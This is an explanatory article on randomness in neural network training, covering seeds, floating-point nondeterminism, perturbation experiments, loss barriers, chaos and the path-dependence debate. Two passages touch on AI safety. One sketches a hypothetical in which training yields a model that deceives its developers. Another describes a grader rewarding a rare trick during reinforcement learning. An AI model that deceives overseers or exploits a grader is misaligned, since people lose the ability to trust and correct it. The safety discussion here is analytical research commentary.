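# Randomness in neural network training, and how small changes become large differences in behaviour

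## How a model is trained, and where chance enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the automatic search for weights that make the function good at some task, such as naming the object in a photograph or predicting the next word of a text. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. One complete training process, from the starting weights to the final ones, is called a run.

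Chance enters a training run at several points, so a developer who trains the same network twice on the same data usually gets two different sets of weights. The two models often have almost the same test score but disagree on many individual questions. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a new method is better or only scored higher by chance. It also makes it unclear how far test results from one model apply to another trained the same way.

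### One step of training

Training a network requires examples with correct answers and a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Calculus gives the gradient of the loss at any setting of the weights. The gradient contains one slope per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight a short distance against its slope lowers the loss.

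Computing the gradient over the whole training set is expensive. Developers therefore use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and moves on to the next batch. One step is

w_new = w_old − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w_old)

where w stands for all the weights, B is the number of examples in the batch, ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, ∇ℓᵢ is its gradient, and the sum runs over the batch. The learning rate η sets the length of the step.

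A network with a single weight, w, shows how the formula works. It predicts w times the input, the loss is the squared error, w starts at 1 and the learning rate is 0.05. It trains on two examples, one at a time: input 2 with right answer 6, and input 1 with right answer 2. On the first example the network predicts 2, the slope is −16, and w moves to 1.8. On the second it predicts 1.8, the slope is −0.4, and w ends at 1.82. In the opposite order, w moves to 1.1 and then to 1.86, so the order of the data alone changes the result. If both runs then see the examples in the same order, the gap in this toy case shrinks by nearly half with each further pass. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether such gaps shrink or grow in a deep network.

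Real runs take many more steps. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They used 50,000 training images, batches of 512 and 500 epochs (passes through the data), which makes about 49,000 steps. Batch size, learning rate and the number of layers are hyperparameters, settings the developer chooses before training.

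Language models go through the same procedure in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and the loss is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models with one billion weights, each trained on 100 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller, more specific dataset. Post-training means the later stages that shape how the model responds. For OLMo 2, an open language model, these are fine-tuning on example answers, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them with a number called the reward, and the update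 makes high-scoring answers more probable.

### The randomness that developers put in

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate, and a random seed controls it. The seed is the starting number for a generator, which always produces the same sequence of "random" numbers from the same seed. With the seed fixed, a training program can repeat its results exactly, though *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that everything else in the environment must be the same too.

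Chance first enters when developers set the starting weights. If every weight began at the same value, all the units in a layer would receive the same gradient and never learn to do different jobs. Developers therefore draw the weights at random, typically from a bell curve around zero. The curve's width depends on how many inputs the layer has, and a well-chosen width keeps the signals inside the network in a range where the gradient is useful. The draw affects accuracy even before training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (Jordan, 2023) found that untrained networks on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 6% to 14% accuracy, with an average of 10%, the same as guessing.

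Chance next enters through the order of the data. The program shuffles the training set, usually again before each epoch, and splits it into batches. The shuffle determines which examples share a batch, and so contribute to the same weight update, and which examples the network sees early in training, when it has learned almost nothing.

Data augmentation changes the examples themselves. The program might flip a photograph or crop it at a random place, so the network receives a slightly different picture each time. Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each step, which is a little like training many different networks at once. Not every developer uses these methods. Chang and colleagues switched dropout off, so their pretraining seed determined only the starting weights and the data order.

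### Rounding, and why a fixed seed is not enough

A seed has no control over the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in a fixed space, often 32 bits, which holds about seven significant decimal digits. Around 100 million, the numbers that the 32-bit format can represent lie 8 apart. Hence:

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

In the second line, the computer works out the bracket first. The format cannot represent the exact answer, −99,999,999. The computer rounds it to −100,000,000 and loses the 1, which is why regrouping a sum can change its total.

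Training consists largely of long sums, computed on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of small processors working at once. The GPU splits each sum into parts, adds up the parts in parallel, and combines the results. In a common method, each group of processors adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which the groups finish depends on scheduling inside the chip, so it changes from one execution to the next. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) simulate this by randomly shuffling a list of numbers and adding it up again. With a million random numbers, in a 64-bit format far more precise than the one above, the total changed by a few ten-trillionths. Software can also change the order of addition. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026)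 notes that some frameworks choose among several algorithms for the same operation while the program is running. Different algorithms can add the same numbers in different orders.

All this is called hardware nondeterminism. Summers and Dinneen point out that developers can't seed it and can only switch it off, which reduced speed by about 15% in their tests.

Errors this small are enough to prevent exact repeatability. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a network 1,000 times to sort scientific papers by topic, with identical inputs and only one nondeterministic operation. After ten epochs, no two of the 1,000 models had the same weights. They all reached similar losses, though, and when only training was nondeterministic, their outputs differed from those of a fully deterministic run by about four parts in a million on average. The experiment is weak evidence about behaviour, because ten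 passes over 2,708 papers give a small error almost no time to grow.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers under four conditions: with every source of chance active; with only the deliberate sources, after software patches had made the arithmetic deterministic; with only the noise from hardware and software, under one fixed seed; and with neither, as a control. The largest case was ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Its average accuracy was 76.6% whichever sources were active, and it varied between runs by a tenth of a percentage point or less. Yet two runs that differed only in the deliberate sources disagreed on 14.89% of the test images, and two that differed only in hardware and software noise disagreed on 14.68%.

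So fixing the seed made runs agree hardly any more often. With both kinds of noise active, they disagreed about as much as with only one, or slightly more. Zhuang and colleagues infer that there is a limit to how much runs of the same recipe can differ, and that removing only one source of noise is hardly worthwhile.

They also found that accuracy varies much more between runs for a single class than for the whole test set. The spread was up to 23 times as large for a single class on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and up to 4 times as large on CIFAR-10. Some of this difference arises because each class has fewer images. A CIFAR-100 class has 100 of the 10,000 test images, and if errors fall independently, an average over a hundredth of the images varies ten times as much. The same arithmetic gives a factor of about 3 for CIFAR-10, which is most of what they saw. Small groups would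 look unstable even if randomness affected every image equally, so the figures are better evidence that small groups get less stable results than that training is especially erratic on them. The instability still affects those groups. In a set of celebrity portraits, men with the trait that the network had to detect made up only 0.8% of the data, and the rate at which it missed them varied 4.6 times as much as the rate for everyone.

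Zhuang and colleagues also tested the effect of addition order alone. They used Google's TPU chips, which execute operations in a fixed order, so runs with a fixed seed repeat exactly. They put all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images into one batch and changed only the order of the images within it. Mathematically, this order doesn't affect the gradient. The trained networks still made different predictions, because adding the numbers in a different order changed the rounding.

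### Which source matters most

Researchers have tried to rank these sources, but their results conflict. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, found that GPU noise had a larger effect than both starting weights and batch order. Zhuang and colleagues mostly found that the deliberate sources had somewhat larger effects than GPU noise. Jordan lists two papers in which starting weights mattered more than data order and one in which data order mattered more.

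Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks for each source of randomness, varying that source alone. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7% of test images when the starting weights varied, 10.6% when the shuffling did and 10.5% when only the low-level arithmetic did. In a small language model, disagreement was 17.3% both when the starting weights varied and when dropout and similar operations did. The researchers argue that training itself amplifies any difference, since changing a single bit of one starting weight produced nearly as much variation as all the sources together. If that holds generally, the size of the first disturbance hardly matters, and there is little point in ranking the sources.

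The amount of variation depends on the network. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) cites earlier work by Pham and colleagues in which the deliberate sources of randomness alone changed accuracy by up to 10.8%, far more than in the ResNet experiments. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the largest variance in Pham's work came from LeNet-5, a small, old network. When Zhuang and colleagues added batch normalisation, a standard technique that keeps signals inside the network on a steady scale, to a small network in their own tests, the spread in its accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points.

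Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers far smaller than current language models, but the basic point about seeds also holds for larger models. Chang and colleagues pretrained a one-billion-weight language model a second time with the same seed. After safety training, the copy differed from the original almost as much as a model pretrained with a new seed did.

### When the model writes its own training data

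In pretraining, the text is fixed before the run begins, so chance can change the order of the text but not its content. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, which depend partly on chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get a different answer each time.

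Suppose a model would use some trick in one answer out of a thousand, and the grader would reward it highly. The trick has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in the first thousand answers. In runs where it appears, the update makes it more probable, so it appears and is rewarded more often. In the other 37% of runs, the trick has not yet been rewarded, and the model learns from other answers, which may make the trick more or less likely later. Chance in the early answers therefore changes what the later training data contain, which shuffling a fixed dataset cannot do.

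Measurements from an earlier kind of reinforcement learning are consistent with this. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) switched on one source of chance at a time and measured how far agents' scores spread across runs. The runs stayed close together at first and moved apart as the agents' experiences and weights diverged. GPU noise had very little effect early on, less than any other source, but its effect then compounded. These agents started from random weights, which leaves more room for runs to diverge than starting from a language model already trained on a large part of the internet. It is therefore uncertain how far the result applies to language models.

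A developer can switch off the random draw by setting the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero. The program then always takes the most probable token, but hosted models still give varying answers to the same question, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Willison (2025) quotes the laboratory's conclusion that the main cause is server load. The server handles requests in batches, batch size changes with the number of other requests, and the arithmetic changes with batch size. The usual explanation had been the race between parallel processors described above.

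### Chance, and choices that work like chance

Many differences between models come from decisions people make about the learning rate, which texts to keep, how strictly to remove duplicates and in what proportions to mix the sources. Jordan defines the configuration as the optimisation method, dataset, network design and hyperparameters together, and the seed as whatever remains.

Pecher et al. (2023), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, also separate "randomness factors" from "systematic choices", but they count the choice of training examples as a randomness factor, along with data order and starting weights. They study training with few labelled examples, where a developer labels one small sample but could just as well have labelled another. Both ways of sorting make sense, because many decisions are deliberate in general but arbitrary in their details.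 Summers and Dinneen used a maximum learning rate of 0.40. A developer could give reasons for choosing that value over 4 or 0.004, but hardly over 0.39. Yet changing it to 0.39 alters every training step from the first, just as a new seed would. The same is true of a filter that drops web pages under 200 words when a cutoff of 190 would have worked equally well.

Unlike a seed, an arbitrary setting can push the result in a consistent direction, so that every run at the higher learning rate shares some tendency. To check for this, researchers can train models with several seeds at each setting and see whether the averages differ by more than the runs within each group do. One run per setting can't separate the setting's effect from chance, and chance differences are large enough to mislead. Jordan cites a finding by Picard that the best and worst seeds for a standard CIFAR-10 training differed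 by 1.3 percentage points in accuracy. For most of that benchmark's history, the two leading methods have differed by less than one point.

### What two runs can disagree about

So far "different" has meant different weights, or different answers on scattered test images. A more worrying possibility is that two runs learn different ways of doing the task without anyone noticing. As an analogy, suppose two people learn to pick ripe mangoes at a market stall where the ripe ones are always both yellow and soft. One goes by colour and the other by touch, but both choose well every week, so nobody watching could tell them apart. Then they visit another town, where the local variety stays green when ripe, and the one who goes by colour can't find any ripe mangoes to buy.

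Colour and softness are features, which are properties of the input that a learner has come to detect and use. The green mangoes are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training examples. Suppose the first shopper relies on colour only because the mangoes were behind glass on her first few visits. Her habit then shows path dependence, because her final behaviour depends on the details and order of her training, even though both cues were later available.

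Researchers disagree about how often small differences in training lead to large differences in behaviour. One view is that training is chaotic and path-dependent, so a small early difference can grow until it determines how the finished model behaves. Another is that runs differ mostly by noise, with each model making its own scattered errors and none really better than the rest. Jordan defends this view for image classifiers trained to completion and tested on inputs like those they learned from. A third view is that data and hyperparameters largely determine what a model learns, and the seed affects only the details.

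All three can be right about different quantities. Across the ResNet-50 runs of Zhuang and colleagues, overall accuracy barely changed, but about one answer in seven did. The network would not have learned to recognise a kind of object missing from its training photographs, whatever seed was used.

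## The view that training is chaotic and its outcome depends on the path

The idea that small early differences grow during training is older than modern deep learning. It appears in Kolen and Pollack's 1990 paper, *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (backpropagation is the standard way of computing the gradient). The best evidence comes from more recent experiments in which researchers removed every source of chance from training, made one tiny change, and compared the finished networks.

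### One changed bit

Summers and Dinneen trained their CIFAR-10 classifier with all randomness fixed, then trained it again after changing one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks differed in accuracy by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, most of this gap had closed, and the networks scored 90.0% and 90.12%.

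To express how unstable this is, they borrowed the condition number from numerical analysis, which compares the change in a result with the change in the input that caused it:

condition number = |change in final result| / |change in starting weights|

Changing one weight by about 4.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ lowered the final test loss by 0.00855, from 0.3519 to 0.34335, a change about 18 million times as large. The reported ratio for accuracy is 260 million, but only because accuracy was measured in percentage points. With accuracy written as a fraction, the same change gives a ratio of 2.6 million.

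The final difference seems to have a ceiling, as Zhuang and colleagues also inferred, and a one-bit change is enough to get close to it. Redrawing all the starting weights is a change billions of times larger, yet it produces about the same spread in final results. Its condition number would therefore be billions of times smaller, so a condition number measured for a one-bit change is not a rate of amplification that applies to changes of any size.

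A result from a single pair of networks could be a fluke, so Summers and Dinneen trained 100, each with one bit changed in a different randomly chosen weight. Pairs of these networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when all sources of randomness were active. On ImageNet, with a larger network and 20 runs, the figures were 20.6% and 20.7%. Jordan later replicated the one-bit result. The effect was weaker on MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where networks disagreed on 0.30% of images with one bit changed and 0.56% with all sources of randomness active.

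The instability requires at least one hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output. Summers and Dinneen repeated the test on linear models, which have none. The altered copies stayed close to the original throughout training and ended with the same prediction on every test image. With one hidden layer added, accuracy varied between runs by about as much as in the 14-layer network. The one-weight network in the previous section was also linear, which is why the gap between its two runs kept shrinking.

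### Copying a network and nudging the copy

The one-bit experiment shows that a change at the very start matters, but not how long this sensitivity lasts. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, designed an experiment to find out:

1. Choose the starting weights, either random or from a pretrained network.
2. Train the network up to some step t.
3. Copy it, and add a small perturbation to the weights of one copy.
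4. Train both copies to the end with the same batches, the same data augmentation and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how far apart they finish.

Frankle and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2020, but gave each copy its own random batches after the split. That design tests whether ordinary training noise separates two networks, but it can't isolate the effect of any one moment because the noise continues throughout training. In the newer design, any difference at the end must come from the single nudge at step t. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that the two copies finished identical without a nudge.

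Their main network was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Most nudges were between 0.01% and 10% of the size of the network's starting weights. Some followed the gradient of one extra batch, roughly as an additional training step would, and others went in random directions.

### Measuring whether two networks have parted

Two networks can have quite different weights and still do the same thing, so the distance between their weights is a poor guide. Kwok and colleagues relied mainly on the loss barrier. It helps to picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every possible setting of the weights is a place. A trained network sits low in some valley. If the ground rises on the straight line from one trained network to another, the two are in different valleys, and the barrier is the height of the rise:

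barrier = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′) ]

Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of trained weights, ℓ is the loss on the training data, and α is the position along the line between θ and θ′. The first term is the loss of a blended network. The other two terms subtract the average of the two networks' own losses, weighted by position α. Kwok and colleagues computed this expression at 11 evenly spaced values of α.

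A small example is a network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs together, and it has to learn to output 1 for both of the inputs 1 and −1. The weights (1, −1) solve this because the first unit handles the positive input and the second handles the negative one. The weights (−1, 1) work equally well, with the roles reversed. Halfway between these solutions both weights are 0, so the output is always 0 and the squared error is 1. Both solutions have a loss of 0, so the barrier between them is 1. If their losses had been 0.1 and 0.3, the barrier at the halfway point would have been measured from their average, 0.2, and the same halfway network would have given a barrier of 0.8.

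The example also shows a weakness of the measure, because there is a barrier between the two networks even though they give the same answer to every input. They differ only in the order of their units, and swapping the units in one of them removes the barrier. Researchers therefore need to check whether reordering the units removes a barrier before treating it as a sign of different behaviour.

### When the sensitivity ends

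Perturbing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training reliably left a large barrier between the finished networks. Kwok and colleagues then perturbed fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single weight was enough, even though the change was much smaller than the errors introduced by hardware nondeterminism.

The sensitivity then fell quickly. The same nudges produced much smaller barriers when they came 0.5% of the way through training, at about step 125. By the halfway point, only a very large nudge, 10% of the size of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Most of the early drop happened during the warm-up, the first 2% of the run, when the learning rate climbs to its maximum. The steps were getting longer at that time, so the network must have become more stable because of a change in its own state, not because of shorter steps.

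In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently found the same pattern using a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, a large barrier appeared only if the perturbation came before about step 2,500. In ResNet-20, the turning point was between steps 100 and 500. Perturbations before the turning point also made the two networks disagree on many test images. They also tracked how strongly an update on one image changes the network's output on other images. This pattern of influence changed a lot early in training, and after the turning point it kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions.

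Kwok and colleagues reordered the units with an algorithm that searches for the ordering that brings two networks' weights closest together, but the barriers stayed as high as before. They acknowledge that a better search might find an ordering that works, but think this unlikely because the same algorithm does lower barriers somewhat between networks with different random starts, while their copies began with the same weights. They also compared how the networks represented the same images in their last inner layers, and found that pairs with higher barriers had less similar representations. Averaging the outputs of two copies also raised accuracy more when their representations differed more, as one would expect if the copies made different mistakes. This is fairly good evidence that the networks compute different functions. It doesn't show much about how important the differences are,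 since all the networks reached about 89% accuracy.

Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, concluded that the beginning of training is not especially sensitive to randomness. They trained networks identically for a number of epochs before introducing randomness. When they introduced it after epoch 50 of 500, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when it was present from the start, and the variation fell only gradually as they introduced it later.

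The two findings can be reconciled because the experiments measured different things. Summers and Dinneen allowed noise at every step after the onset and measured the spread in accuracy. Kwok and colleagues made a single small perturbation and measured the barriers between networks. They also found that networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different representations, probably because two networks in the same valley can answer individual images differently. So noise throughout training probably changes the answers to some images, while the valley a network ends up in is determined very early. The valley matters more for the claim that training is path-dependent.

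### Settings that make training more or less stable

Kwok and colleagues repeated the experiment with different hyperparameters. Training became more stable when they lengthened the warm-up from 2% to 20% of the run, which made the early steps shorter. The most stable single setting was a wider and shallower network, with 8 layers instead of 20 and a similar number of weights. Kwok and colleagues suggest this is because very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, which would fit the stability that Summers and Dinneen saw in linear models. Adam, an alternative to plain gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, made training less stable.

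Their account of two other settings contradicts itself. In the main text they report that larger batches make training more stable and that weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step, makes it less stable. In the appendix they report the opposite for both. Earlier work by Altıntaş and colleagues supports the main text on batch size, but the effect of weight decay remains unclear.

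No setting removed the instability at the start of training. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up reduced it more than either did alone, but nudges at the first step still produced barriers. All these networks scored between 88% and 90% on the test set, so a developer choosing among the settings by accuracy would hardly notice that runs diverge more easily in some than in others.

### Does pretraining settle the matter?

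If early training is the sensitive phase, a pretrained network should be well past it when fine-tuning begins. Image classifiers fit this prediction. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, then did the reverse. When they fine-tuned from late pretraining checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), barriers stayed close to zero for nudges of up to 1%. When they started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the network was about as unstable as one trained from scratch.

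Robert Kirk made a similar argument about language models in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. He suggested that after long pretraining, one set of features is clearly the most useful for the new task, so every fine-tuning run ends up using it, whereas after shorter pretraining, several sets seem equally useful and different runs end up using different ones. He pointed out that fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, often have barriers between them, while copies of RoBERTa, a version with much longer pretraining, do not. Large language models are usually trained on their text only once, and training stops well before the loss has levelled off. Kirk therefore expected fine-tuning them to be path-dependent, and thought that longer pretraining would make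 it less so.

Later experiments don't consistently support this. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of BERT from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, both of which involve judging whether one text answers or follows from another, the last checkpoint had the highest barriers. They saw the same tendency in a one-billion-weight version of OLMo, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. An image model that had an extra round of training before the experiment had barriers about ten times as high as its counterpart without that round.

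Comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run isolates the effect of longer pretraining better than comparing BERT with RoBERTa, which was trained on more data as well as for longer. Kirk cited one study that compared checkpoints and supported him, though he noted that it trained only one pair of models per experiment. The effect of longer pretraining probably depends on the task. Kwok and colleagues speculate that a model can fit its pretraining data so closely that small disturbances during fine-tuning affect it more.

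### Is it chaos?

In everyday speech "chaotic" means little more than unpredictable. In the mathematics of systems that change over time, the central idea is that nearby starting points separate exponentially:

gap after t steps ≈ starting gap × e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is positive, the gap grows by a fixed factor at every step. With λ = 0.69 it doubles each time, so a gap of one billionth exceeds 1 after 30 steps. A gap that grew by only one billionth per step would take about a billion steps to reach 1. If λ is zero, the gap can still grow, but more slowly than any exponential, and if λ is negative, it stays bounded. A system with many variables has many exponents, one for each direction, and the largest eventually determines how fast the gap grows.

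Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf, in *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, a 2022 paper, show where a positive exponent could come from. Take two copies of a network whose weights differ by a small gap δ in one direction, and let h be the curvature of the loss in that direction, meaning how fast the slope changes as the weight changes. Their slopes then differ by hδ. One step of gradient descent moves each copy by the learning rate η times its own slope, so the new gap is

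δ_new = δ − ηhδ = (1 − ηh)δ

In the one-weight example of the previous section, the two data points give curvatures of 8 and 2, and the learning rate is 0.05. A step on the first point therefore multiplies the gap by 0.6 and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.9, so a full pass multiplies it by 0.54.

The gap grows instead when 1 − ηh is larger than 1 or smaller than −1. The first happens when the curvature h is negative, as on top of a ridge, where two balls placed side by side roll away from each other. With h = −2 and the same learning rate, the gap grows by 10% per step and is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The second happens when h exceeds 2/η, so the valley is steep enough that each step overshoots the bottom and lands further up the other side. The loss of a linear model has no negative curvature, so with a moderate learning rate its gaps can't grow in either of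 these ways.

Herrmann and colleagues used networks small enough to compute the curvature in every direction at every training step. Nearly all the growth in the gaps between training runs came from negative curvature. When they blocked movement in the directions where gaps would grow, the networks got stuck at much lower accuracy. Blocking the directions of positive curvature instead did little harm. If this holds for larger networks, developers can't simply remove the instability, because runs separate in the same directions in which the network has most to learn.

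They also computed exponents over whole stretches of training. These were positive at first and fell towards zero, which means that nearby networks diverged exponentially early on and more slowly later. Their weights kept drifting apart even after accuracy had levelled off, and the researchers could model this drift as steady growth plus a random walk.

Kwok and colleagues looked for the same exponential growth in ResNet-20 and found it neither in the distance between the weights nor in the barrier. Different methods may explain part of the conflict. Herrmann and colleagues calculated what would happen to an infinitely small gap, while Kwok and colleagues tracked real gaps of different sizes. The curves for these sizes were almost indistinguishable, even though some gaps started a thousand times larger than others, so the small gaps must have caught up with the large ones. A short burst of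 very fast growth that soon levelled off would produce this result, and might end too soon to show as an exponential curve across the whole run. Neither paper tests this possible explanation.

Whether small differences grow also depends on the learning rate. In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, using the whole training set at every step so that no randomness remained. They changed each starting weight by at most 10⁻⁸ and measured the gap between the original and altered runs. The gap initially grew exponentially, but only at some learning rates. The loss fell smoothly at low rates and irregularly at intermediate ones, and learning failed at very high rates. The lowest learning rate at which the gap grew exponentially from nearly every starting point was also the rate at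 which the network needed the fewest epochs to reach 90% accuracy. Developers who tune the learning rate for speed may therefore end up near the edge of chaos without intending to.

Training is chaotic in the loose sense that tiny causes have large effects. Researchers have shown chaos in the strict sense only in small networks, for part of training or for some learning rates. Whether training is strictly chaotic matters less here than whether the finished models differ, because even slowly growing differences can separate two runs if training is long enough.

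### What path dependence would mean for AI safety

The 2022 Alignment Forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two extremes of how much the details of training could affect a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When path dependence is high, the circuits that a network forms early (groups of units that together do part of the task) vary from run to run and remain until the end of training. The order of learning also matters, because a feature learned early can fill a role before any alternative develops. When path dependence is low, every run produces much the same model, because better circuits replace the early ones late in training and the differences between runs disappear.

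In one of the post's examples, a network first learns either feature A or feature B. A leads to C, B leads to D, and the network can't have both C and D. C could make the model accept correction from people, while D could make it deceive them. A developer who sees C halfway through training can then expect it in the finished model, and one who sees D still has time to act. In another version, a new component, E, appears near the end of training and destroys both C and D, so a developer who was reassured by seeing C halfway through would have been wrong to rely on it.

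High path dependence would make early tests more informative and early interventions more powerful. It would also make safety harder to copy, because a laboratory that followed another's published method with small changes might get a model with different tendencies. The post suggests that laboratories might then have to reproduce each other's procedures very exactly. The advantage of low path dependence is that one laboratory's result would be a good guide to another's.

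The post doesn't take a side on which picture is right, and it warns that "path dependence" covers several properties that may not occur together. One is how well the middle of a run predicts its end, and another is how well one run predicts another. Training could be predictable in both ways or in neither. A third is whether runs that differ are spread over a continuous range or fall into a few distinct clusters. If there are two clusters, the outcome is bimodal, and a weak intervention fades completely while a slightly stronger one changes the result permanently.

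In the comments, one reader offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current designs, because researchers who repeat each other's training generally get the same results. Another disagreed, citing a small network of 500 units. When trained with a penalty on large weights for only the first 100 steps, the network learned a different boundary between its two classes than it did with no penalty, and it kept that boundary for at least 5,000 more steps. He added that a simple deliberate change could lead to a different result even if nearly every random start led to the same one. A developer could deliberately produce an outcome that random variation might produce only once in 10¹⁵ runs.

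The first reader then agreed with this picture but declined to call it path dependence, because in ordinary training the path would still make no difference. The two had been making predictions about different questions. Repeating a run with new seeds tests whether chance changes the outcome, but not what a deliberate change would do. A third commenter expected path dependence to be low for the loss and moderate to high for particular behaviours and internal representations. That fits the image classifiers, which reach the same accuracy despite the barriers between them.

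Other readers doubted that the question has one answer for all of machine learning. One noted that language models of many sizes form induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated pattern in a text, at around the same point in training, which is evidence against path dependence. Another expected path dependence mainly in training where the model's own behaviour affects its later data, as in reinforcement learning, and much less in pretraining on fixed text.

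The experiments on nudged copies partly support the post's hopes. If a network settles into its valley in the first few percent of training, a check soon afterwards could reveal something lasting, provided that the valley determines the behaviour the developer cares about. Changing one weight at the start sends the network to a different valley, but nobody can predict which one or whether it will be better, so this doesn't give a developer control. To steer training, a developer needs an intervention that pushes every run the same way and has a lasting effect, such as the weight penalty in the 500-unit network. Zhou and colleagues cite another example from work by Achille and colleagues, in which poor-quality data did permanent damage early in training, but the network could recover if the same data came later.

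## The view that differences between runs are mostly noise

Training can be extremely sensitive to tiny disturbances and still produce an equally good model every time. Jordan (2023) made the fullest case for this in *Calibrated Chaos*, and in the subtitle he called variance between runs "harmless and inevitable". He gave the revised version, presented in 2024, the more neutral title *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, and he removed a remark from the abstract that variance matters less in practice than researchers had thought.

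Jordan, who replicated the one-bit result, accepts that training is unstable. In his single-epoch runs, varying just one of the starting weights, the data order or the augmentation gave 25–40% less spread in accuracy than varying all three. In his 64-epoch runs, varying the starting weights alone gave nearly the full spread. He disagrees with the path-dependent view over whether this instability makes some finished models better than others.

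### Lucky seeds

Jordan trained a 9-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs at each length, and tested every network on the same 10,000 images. The standard deviation of their accuracy (roughly the typical distance from the average) fell from 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs to 0.149 after 64, when the average accuracy was 94.42%.

Even with a standard deviation of only 0.149, the best and worst of 60,000 runs differ by more than a point. If the best seeds really produce better networks, developers should search for them.

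Jordan tested this by splitting the test images into two halves and picking the quarter of runs that scored best on the first half. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve, these runs were about a quarter of a point above average on the first half, but they were only 0.02 points above average on the second. Most of their advantage had come from luck with particular images, so a developer who keeps the best of many seeds gains almost nothing on new images of the same kind.

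### Errors that fall independently

To explain the spread, Jordan proposed that a network's errors on different images are independent. Some images are harder than others, but a run that gets one image wrong is no more likely than usual to get another wrong. Each image then works like a separate biased coin, which every run tosses again. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. The variance of accuracy (the square of the standard deviation) is then

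variance = Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) / n²

An image that every run gets right, or every run gets wrong, adds nothing to the sum. An image that half the runs get wrong adds 0.25, the maximum. Suppose every run gets the same 90 of 100 test images right and has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 10. The sum is then 2.5 and the variance of the accuracy is 2.5/10,000, so the standard deviation is about 1.6 percentage points.

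For the 64-epoch networks, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149. A simpler calculation, which gives every image the same chance of error, predicts 0.23 points, and its variance is about 2.5 times too large. It overestimates the spread because the same hard images are misclassified in run after run, and these errors lower accuracy without adding to the differences between runs. For any given average accuracy, the simpler estimate is the largest spread that independent errors can produce, so a spread above it is a sign that some runs really are better than others.

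The small gap between 0.145 and 0.149 makes it possible to estimate how much the networks differ in true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. A better network is right more often on all sorts of images, so its successes come together, and this adds variance that the formula for independent errors leaves out. Jordan proved that the excess, with a tiny correction, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

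true variance = n/(n − 1) × (observed variance − variance from independent errors)

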